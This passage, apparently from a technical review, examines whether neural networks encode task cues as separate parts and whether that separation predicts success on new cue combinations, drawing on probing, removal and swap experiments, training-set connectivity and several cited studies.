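In another test, the researchers removed the direction in the network's internal activity that best separated the layouts. Further classifiers could then recover little of the layout, but they could usually still recover shape and edge style. This looks like good evidence that the network stores the three properties separately.

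The researchers then gave the altered activity to the classifier that named the classes. If it relied on the part they had removed, it should have confused classes that differed only in layout. Instead, its accuracy on layout stayed far above chance. All five networks failed this test, and they also failed when the researchers removed shape or edge style. Removing more directions didn't help, because accuracy then fell for every property, including those that should have been unaffected.

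Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent "oval" and "horizontal" separately and also represent their combination as a unit, with the naming step using only the combination. In the cue study's terms, the networks would have both a compositional and a conjunctive code, and the conjunctive one would determine the answer. They would pass a test that only looks for separate parts, even though the naming step would not use those parts.

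The removal method could also explain the failure. It deletes only linear information, and one round may leave other copies of a property that the naming classifier can use. Lovering and Pavlick say that they cannot tell these explanations apart and that newer removal methods might give a different result.

Later studies have found similar gaps in other networks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered many task variables in a model that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles, but removing the directions the probes found often did little more damage than removing random ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a probe that separates truthful from deceptive answers in a language model, but many of the features the probe relied on had little influence on the model's behaviour.

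A network may still use information even if an intervention on it has no effect. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied a language model that works out its task from examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task perfectly from the model's activity at a single position in the text. Yet replacing that activity with activity from another task never changed what the model did, in any of its 28 layers. When the researchers replaced the activity at the answers to all the examples at once, the model switched to the other task in up to 96% of trials. The model held several copies of the information, and any one of them was enough. Even with all of them replaced, only 7 of the 56 pairs of tasks switched at least half the time, so redundancy was not the only obstacle.

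### Swapping the halves of the cue layer

Zhang and colleagues changed the input cues and recorded how halves A and B responded, but did not intervene on the halves. A simple test of whether the network uses them would be to copy half A from a trial with the colour cue into a trial with the shape cue, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the network now judges colour and still answers with the same finger.

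In Gate_2, the cues can reach the output only through Dense1, so any cue that affects the output must act through A, B or both. B changes slightly when the cue switches from colour to shape, so we can't conclude that the cue acts only through A. The hard feature in the two-feature network shows that a small change can be enough to determine an answer. The swap would test whether the small changes in B affect the output.

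The two trials should differ in both cues. If they had the same finger cue, A could carry finger information without affecting the result, because it would bring along the finger that was already in use. Suppose the network receives a red circle with the shape and index-finger cues, and the copied activity comes from a trial with the colour and middle-finger cues. These are the predictions if A carries only the feature and B only the finger:

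| Copied into the trial | Feature judged | Predicted response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | circle | right press, index finger |
| Half A | red | left press, index finger |
| Half B | circle | right press, middle finger |
| Both halves | red | left press, middle finger |

The last row is a check that the researcher did the swap correctly. Copying both halves recreates all of the other trial's cue signals, so the network must respond as it normally would to those cues.

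The response after copying only half A could turn out in several ways:

| Response | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Left press, index finger | A controls which feature the network judges, and its slight response to the finger cue does no harm |
| Right press, index finger | A alone does not control the feature; B's small change may do so, or each half may be able to keep the old feature in place |
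| Either press, middle finger | A also carries finger information that the network uses |
| A finger that neither trial called for | The network can use A and B only in certain combinations, as in a conjunctive code |

If copying A changes nothing, the researcher can copy B alone. If the network then switches from judging shape to judging colour, B carries the feature despite its high similarity score. If copying either half alone doesn't change which feature the network judges, but copying both does, the network may hold the information twice, like the language model that learned from examples.

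A single stimulus isn't enough to tell which feature the network judges, because colour and shape require the same press for some stimuli, such as the red triangle. In Multi-4, the researcher can run all sixteen stimuli and compare the presses with the rule for each feature. A network that judges colour will match the colour rule on all sixteen stimuli and the rule for any other feature on eight.

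The researcher also needs to know that the network can perform the task the swap should produce. If it gets "colour with index finger" wrong when it receives those cues normally, an error after the swap is weak evidence about the halves. In the rich environment, if each cue appears in three of the twelve training tasks, there are 48 swaps of half A for which the network was trained on both original tasks and the resulting task. The poor environment has no such swaps, because every recombination of its cues is untrained.

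Two control swaps would help to interpret the result. Copying A from a trial with the same sensory cue but a different finger should not change the response. Copying the same number of randomly chosen units from Dense1 should work less well than copying A. If it works equally well, the division into halves makes no difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows the value of such controls in language models, where the success of a swap depended on the layer. Swapping activity between two inputs never transferred the answer in the first few layers, but in the most effective layer it did so at least 92% of the time in all but the smallest models.

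Copying half A gradually would give more information than copying it all at once:

A_t = (1 − t) A_shape + t A_colour

The researcher raises t from 0 to 1 and notes where the press changes. Moving half B in a similar way, from its colour value to its shape value and beyond, would help set the limit for an equivalence test of B's invariance to the sensory cue.

*Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum et al., 2026) uses a very similar swap to train a model. The model represents the skill of a racing driver or baseball batter as a list of numbers divided into slices, one for each subskill. Some training steps replace one slice with another person's and require the predicted behaviour to show that person's level of the subskill. These steps check only the swapped subskill, so they do not directly penalise side effects on the rest. A swap in Gate_2 would have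 to check both the feature and the finger. It would also be stronger evidence of what ordinary training produces, because Gate_2 was never trained on swaps.

MLP_2 is harder to test because it has no predefined halves to swap. Copying a whole layer from another trial would give the later layers the same input they received in that trial, so the network would always produce that trial's answer. The researcher would instead have to search for a subspace for each cue, as described earlier, and swap that. A successful swap would mean that MLP_2 has separate, usable parts that the layer-by-layer scores did not detect. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the search might have found the wrong subspace.

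## Whether separated cues predict success on new tasks

Swapping the halves would show whether Gate_2 uses separate parts on tasks it can already perform. The last premise is that a network with separate parts for the feature and the finger will handle pairings of the two that it has never practised, and will still perform its old tasks while it learns new ones.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence for this premise is that Gate_2 has the most selective profile and usually the highest accuracy. But design, richness, profile and accuracy all vary together in their comparison, so the selective profile could be a by-product of whatever raises accuracy.

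A better test keeps design and richness fixed and checks whether accuracy and profile still vary together. In the same study, the researchers ran such a test in the middle environment of Multi-4. They always trained on eight of the sixteen tasks and changed only which eight.

### Connected and disconnected tasks

Zhang and colleagues draw each set of training tasks as a graph. Each cue is a point, and each task is a line joining a sensory cue to a motor cue. A set is connected if you can travel from any cue to any other along the lines. Here are two sets from Multi-2:

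| Training tasks | Graph |
| --- | --- |
| Colour with index finger, shape with middle finger | colour — index, and separately shape — middle |
| The same two, plus shape with index finger | colour — index — shape — middle |

The first set is disconnected and the second is connected. In the second, the only new task is colour with the middle finger, which joins the two ends of the chain. The network has practised the index finger with both features and shape with both fingers, so it can't always identify the task from one cue.

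Connecting 2n cues takes at least 2n − 1 tasks, which is seven in Multi-4. The poor environment has four tasks, so it is always disconnected. The rich environment has twelve and is connected whenever every cue appears in it. The earlier comparison of poor and rich environments therefore also compared disconnected environments with connected ones.

### One code, three training sets

A calculation shows why the links could matter even when the code is perfectly separated. Suppose a layer has eight units, one for each cue in Multi-4. The cues are four features (colour, shape, size and orientation) and four fingers (index, middle, ring and little). Starting from zero weights, a linear readout learns by gradient descent on squared error to name the relevant feature. This finds the smallest weights that fit the training tasks. The readout then receives a new task, colour with the ring finger.

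| Training tasks | Score for "colour" | Highest score for a wrong feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four fixed pairs: colour–index, shape–middle, size–ring, orientation–little | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two blocks: colour and shape with index and middle; size and orientation with ring and little | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One loop: colour–index–orientation–little–size–ring–shape–middle–colour | 1 | 0 |

With fixed pairs, the readout relies equally on both cues. Colour and the ring finger point to different answers, so the result is a tie. With two blocks, the ring finger still counts as some evidence for size and orientation. The training tasks fully determine the answer only in the loop, which is connected. The code is the same in all three rows, so any score for how well the code separates the cues is also the same.

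The two-block row also shows that disconnected training does not always lead to failure. The training tasks do not determine the answer, but the bias towards small weights happens to favour the right one. Real networks are not linear, so they may have different biases.

### Results with eight training tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared two connected sets with two disconnected ones. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the ranges covering different sets and, for the attention models, different designs:

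| | Connected sets | Disconnected sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tasks, MLP_2 | 38.17–43.47 | 0–16.12 |
| New tasks, attention models | 54.36–88.15 | 0–65.34 |
| Old tasks, MLP_2 | 57.17–73.08 | 1.46–51.73 |
| Old tasks, attention models | 89.13–97.63 | 14.97–89.54 |

The zeros are below the 12.5% that guessing would give, probably because two of the motor cues have no lines in one disconnected set. The eight training tasks then pair all four features with just two fingers, and every new task needs one of the other two. If a ring-finger press is never the target during training, the network learns not to make one. The second regime trains only the new fingers, which would also explain why MLP_2 scored as low as 1.46% on the old tasks afterwards.

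*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) counts a test as compositional only if all its components appeared in training. By that definition, the zeros are not failures to recombine familiar parts. The other disconnected set is more informative and probably accounts for MLP_2's 16.12% on new tasks, still 22 points below its score on the worse of the two connected sets. The gap is less clear for the attention models, because their best disconnected result is higher than their weakest connected one.

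The cue-sensitivity profiles hardly changed between connected and disconnected sets. Gate_2 kept its division between halves A and B in both, and MLP_2 had no selective layer in either. If the profile determined success on new tasks, it should have changed along with accuracy.

For one disconnected set, the researchers report only sensory-cue changes, so half of the two-by-two test is missing. This also conflicts with their description of the set. If the isolated cues are motor cues, a trained and an untrained task can never share a finger, so only motor-cue changes are possible. The zeros suggest that the description is right, because a network with two unfamiliar sensory cues could still use the correct finger and would be right about half the time. Either way, the complete evidence for an unchanged profile in disconnected training comes from only one of fifteen possible sets. The scores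 are also averages that can miss real changes, so separation may have changed more than the profiles suggest.

Zhang and colleagues propose that richness helps a network learn separate parts, while connectivity determines whether it can reuse them.

They also trained networks on all seventeen distinct connected sets. Accuracy on new tasks was 35–46% for MLP_2, 53–73% for Concat_2 and 84–93% for Gate_2, so network design strongly affects accuracy at a fixed richness. The average distance between two cues ranged from 2 to 2.64 lines. Concat_2 did worse as this distance grew (r = −0.88), but the trend for Gate_2 was not significant. MLP_2 showed no reliable trend on new tasks, though it retained old tasks better when the distance was longer (r = 0.76). This suggests that sharing cues between tasks causes more overwriting in a network without separate cue pathways.

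None of this distinguishes the effect of the profile from that of the design. Comparing the 50 networks of one design, all trained on the same set, would better isolate the effect of the profile. If separating the cues helps, the networks that separate them most clearly should do best on new tasks.

### Perfectly separated inputs

Montero and colleagues had already tested separation more directly, using models that rebuild images from a short internal code. They left some images out of training, then tested whether the models could draw them. The easiest test left out one small group of images, such as ellipses of a certain size and angle in one corner. A harder test left out every square on the right side of the image, although the models had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The hardest left out every shape on the right, so it tested unfamiliar positions rather than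 new combinations.

All the models passed the easiest test and failed the other two, however disentangled their codes were. The researchers also trained a model that received the true shape, size, angle and position as input, so its code was perfectly disentangled. It had a lower error than the others but still couldn't draw a square on the right. The more disentangled models tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen in that position, while the entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the correct place.

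Missing links between shapes and sides can't explain this failure. Squares and ellipses both appeared on the left, and ellipses also appeared on the right, so the graph of shapes and sides was connected. The task was harder than naming a cue because whether a pixel should be white depends on shape and position jointly, so a network can't get it right by adding a separate contribution from each.

In a further experiment, the model had to change one property of an image to match a second image, which forces it to recombine properties. The error is a negative log-likelihood, so lower is better:

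| Missing from training | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One small group | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| All combinations of two values | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| A whole range of values | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The codes were fairly well disentangled in all three cases, but the model succeeded only in the first.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) investigated where such networks go wrong. The network received the horizontal and vertical position of a spot through separate units and had to draw the spot. Training included every horizontal and every vertical position but left out the combinations in the middle of the image. When asked for a spot there, the network drew several, as though overlaying images from its training. The researchers measured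 factorization layer by layer and found that it declined with depth, as later layers mixed the two positions again.

In the cue study, the clearest separation is in Dense1, the first layer to process the cues. A selective profile there doesn't guarantee that later layers combine the two signals correctly for a new pairing.

Liang and colleagues also found two remedies. One was to give each position its own set of image-sized filters and penalise complicated filters. The other was to add training images that each contained a single vertical or horizontal stripe, and so showed only one position. With spots alone, the number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly with the cube of the image's width, so doubling the width required about eight times as many. Doubling the width only doubled the number needed when stripes were added. Both remedies led the network to represent each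 position separately in the same format as the output, which the separate inputs had not done.

### When adding up the parts fails

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, offer a theory of such failures. They studied kernel models, which learn only a weighted sum over a fixed set of features. The features treat all components alike, so the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For two components, such as a sensory cue z₁ and a motor cue z₂, the model's output on a training example is

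f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term is specific to the pair, so the model can use it to memorise training examples. The model has learned no such term for a new pair, so its output is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). It can therefore succeed on new pairs only if the right answer is a sum of one value for each component.

Even then, memorising can distort the answer. Suppose each component stands for a hidden number and the model has to add the two. During training, it relies partly on the pair terms, so the single-component terms come out too small. If p values of each component appeared with every value of the other, the outputs for new pairs shrink by the factor

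m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S is the share of the representation that encodes each single component. When the representation contains no pair information, S is 0.5 and m is 1, so there is no distortion. If S is 0.4 and p is 1, m is 0.67, and a true sum of 6 comes out as 4. With p at 5, m rises to 0.91. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this effect a memorization leak. A network could have a separate part for each cue and still suffer from it, if it also encodes the pairs.

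In their second task, which closely resembles the sensory half of the cue study, a context cue indicates which of two features determines the answer. A code made up only of separate components can't learn even the training examples, because the same feature value must count in one context and be ignored in the other. The model needs some features that combine context with feature value, such as "colour is relevant and the object is red". Gate_2 can form these combinations by multiplying the stimulus by half A. A network therefore has to mix its cues with the stimulus somewhere, so separation in every layer would be a flaw.

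This task also allows a shortcut. Each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The hardest version leaves out of training every case where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining cases, the context alone predicts the answer two thirds of the time. A model that relies on this pattern and memorises the exceptions will be wrong on every case left out. The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on those cases, depending on how strongly they represented the combinations of context and feature. Many more of them succeeded in an easier version, where the context predicted only 9/16 of the answers.

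The researchers then trained three common kinds of image network on versions of these tasks. The networks' sums for new pairs were also too small. On the context task, they scored above chance in the easier versions and below chance in the hardest. The theory therefore predicts the pattern of errors in networks that learn their own features, but not their exact accuracies.

### Evidence for a link

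Other recent experiments do find that separation and success go together. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers to name two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. They varied the share of possible combinations that appeared in training:

| Combinations in training | Internal representation | Accuracy on new combinations |
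| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10% | A classifier recovers the properties less than 80% of the time | Chance |
| 25–75% | A classifier recovers them every time | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Close to a sum of one vector per property (R² above 0.8), with directions nearly at right angles | Over 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, information about both properties is fully available, but the network still makes many mistakes on new combinations. Accuracy became high only when the representation also had an additive, factorized structure. However, more varied training could have caused the structure and the higher accuracy independently, the same problem as with richness in the cue study. The researchers used the test set to choose the best version of each network, so the accuracies are biased upward. Training on up to four times as many images of the same combinations helped little.

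The same group later argued that this structure is necessary. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers a fixed representation with a linear readout for each two-valued property. They require that a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations gets every other combination right, and that all these readouts assign the same probabilities. They prove that, under standard training, the representation must then be a sum of one vector per property, with the directions for different properties at right angles. They also prove that such a representation is sufficient under the same conditions.

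For two properties, the permitted training sets contain three of the four combinations. These are exactly the connected sets of Multi-2, so the proof does not cover disconnected training. The proof concerns the representation that feeds the final linear readout, so it does not apply to Dense1 either. The requirement of identical probabilities is also strict, since a network could get every answer right without meeting it.

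In pretrained image models, the additive structure explained 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% in a random baseline. The average cosine between directions for different properties was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Uselis and colleagues also found that models with more additive structure were more accurate on new combinations. These models differ in size and training too, so the correlation doesn't show that the additive structure made them more accurate.

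Networks do not seem to need a special design to generalize across related tasks. *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports that standard networks learn to do so as data and model size increase, as long as training covers enough of the task space. When the networks succeed, a linear classifier can recover the components of the task from their activity. A modular design does not always help, either. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) reports that an ordinary network beat a modular one on a sine-wave task, although a special training method for the modules reversed the result.

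### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

Separating the cues does not guarantee success on new tasks. The clearest counterexample is the model that failed despite receiving the true shape and position as separate inputs, because its failure can't be due to a poor measurement of disentanglement.

Whether a network needs separated cues depends on how well it has to do on new tasks. Entangled models passed Montero's easiest test, probably by relying on similar training images. MLP_2 reached 66% on new tasks in the rich environment without a selective layer, though it may contain separate subspaces that the layer scores missed. The 2026 proof is good evidence that reliable success across many training sets requires factorization in the final representation. But this factorization does not require each cue to have its own units or its own half of a layer, which is the kind of separation that cue-sensitivity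 profiles measure.

The evidence that separation helps is stronger, but most of it is correlational. Liang and colleagues came closest to a causal test: they changed how a network represented the two positions, and its accuracy on new combinations rose. But one remedy changed the design and the other changed the training images, so separation was not the only difference. Gate_2's selective profile is therefore a reason to expect some success on new pairings, but the choice of training tasks can matter at least as much.
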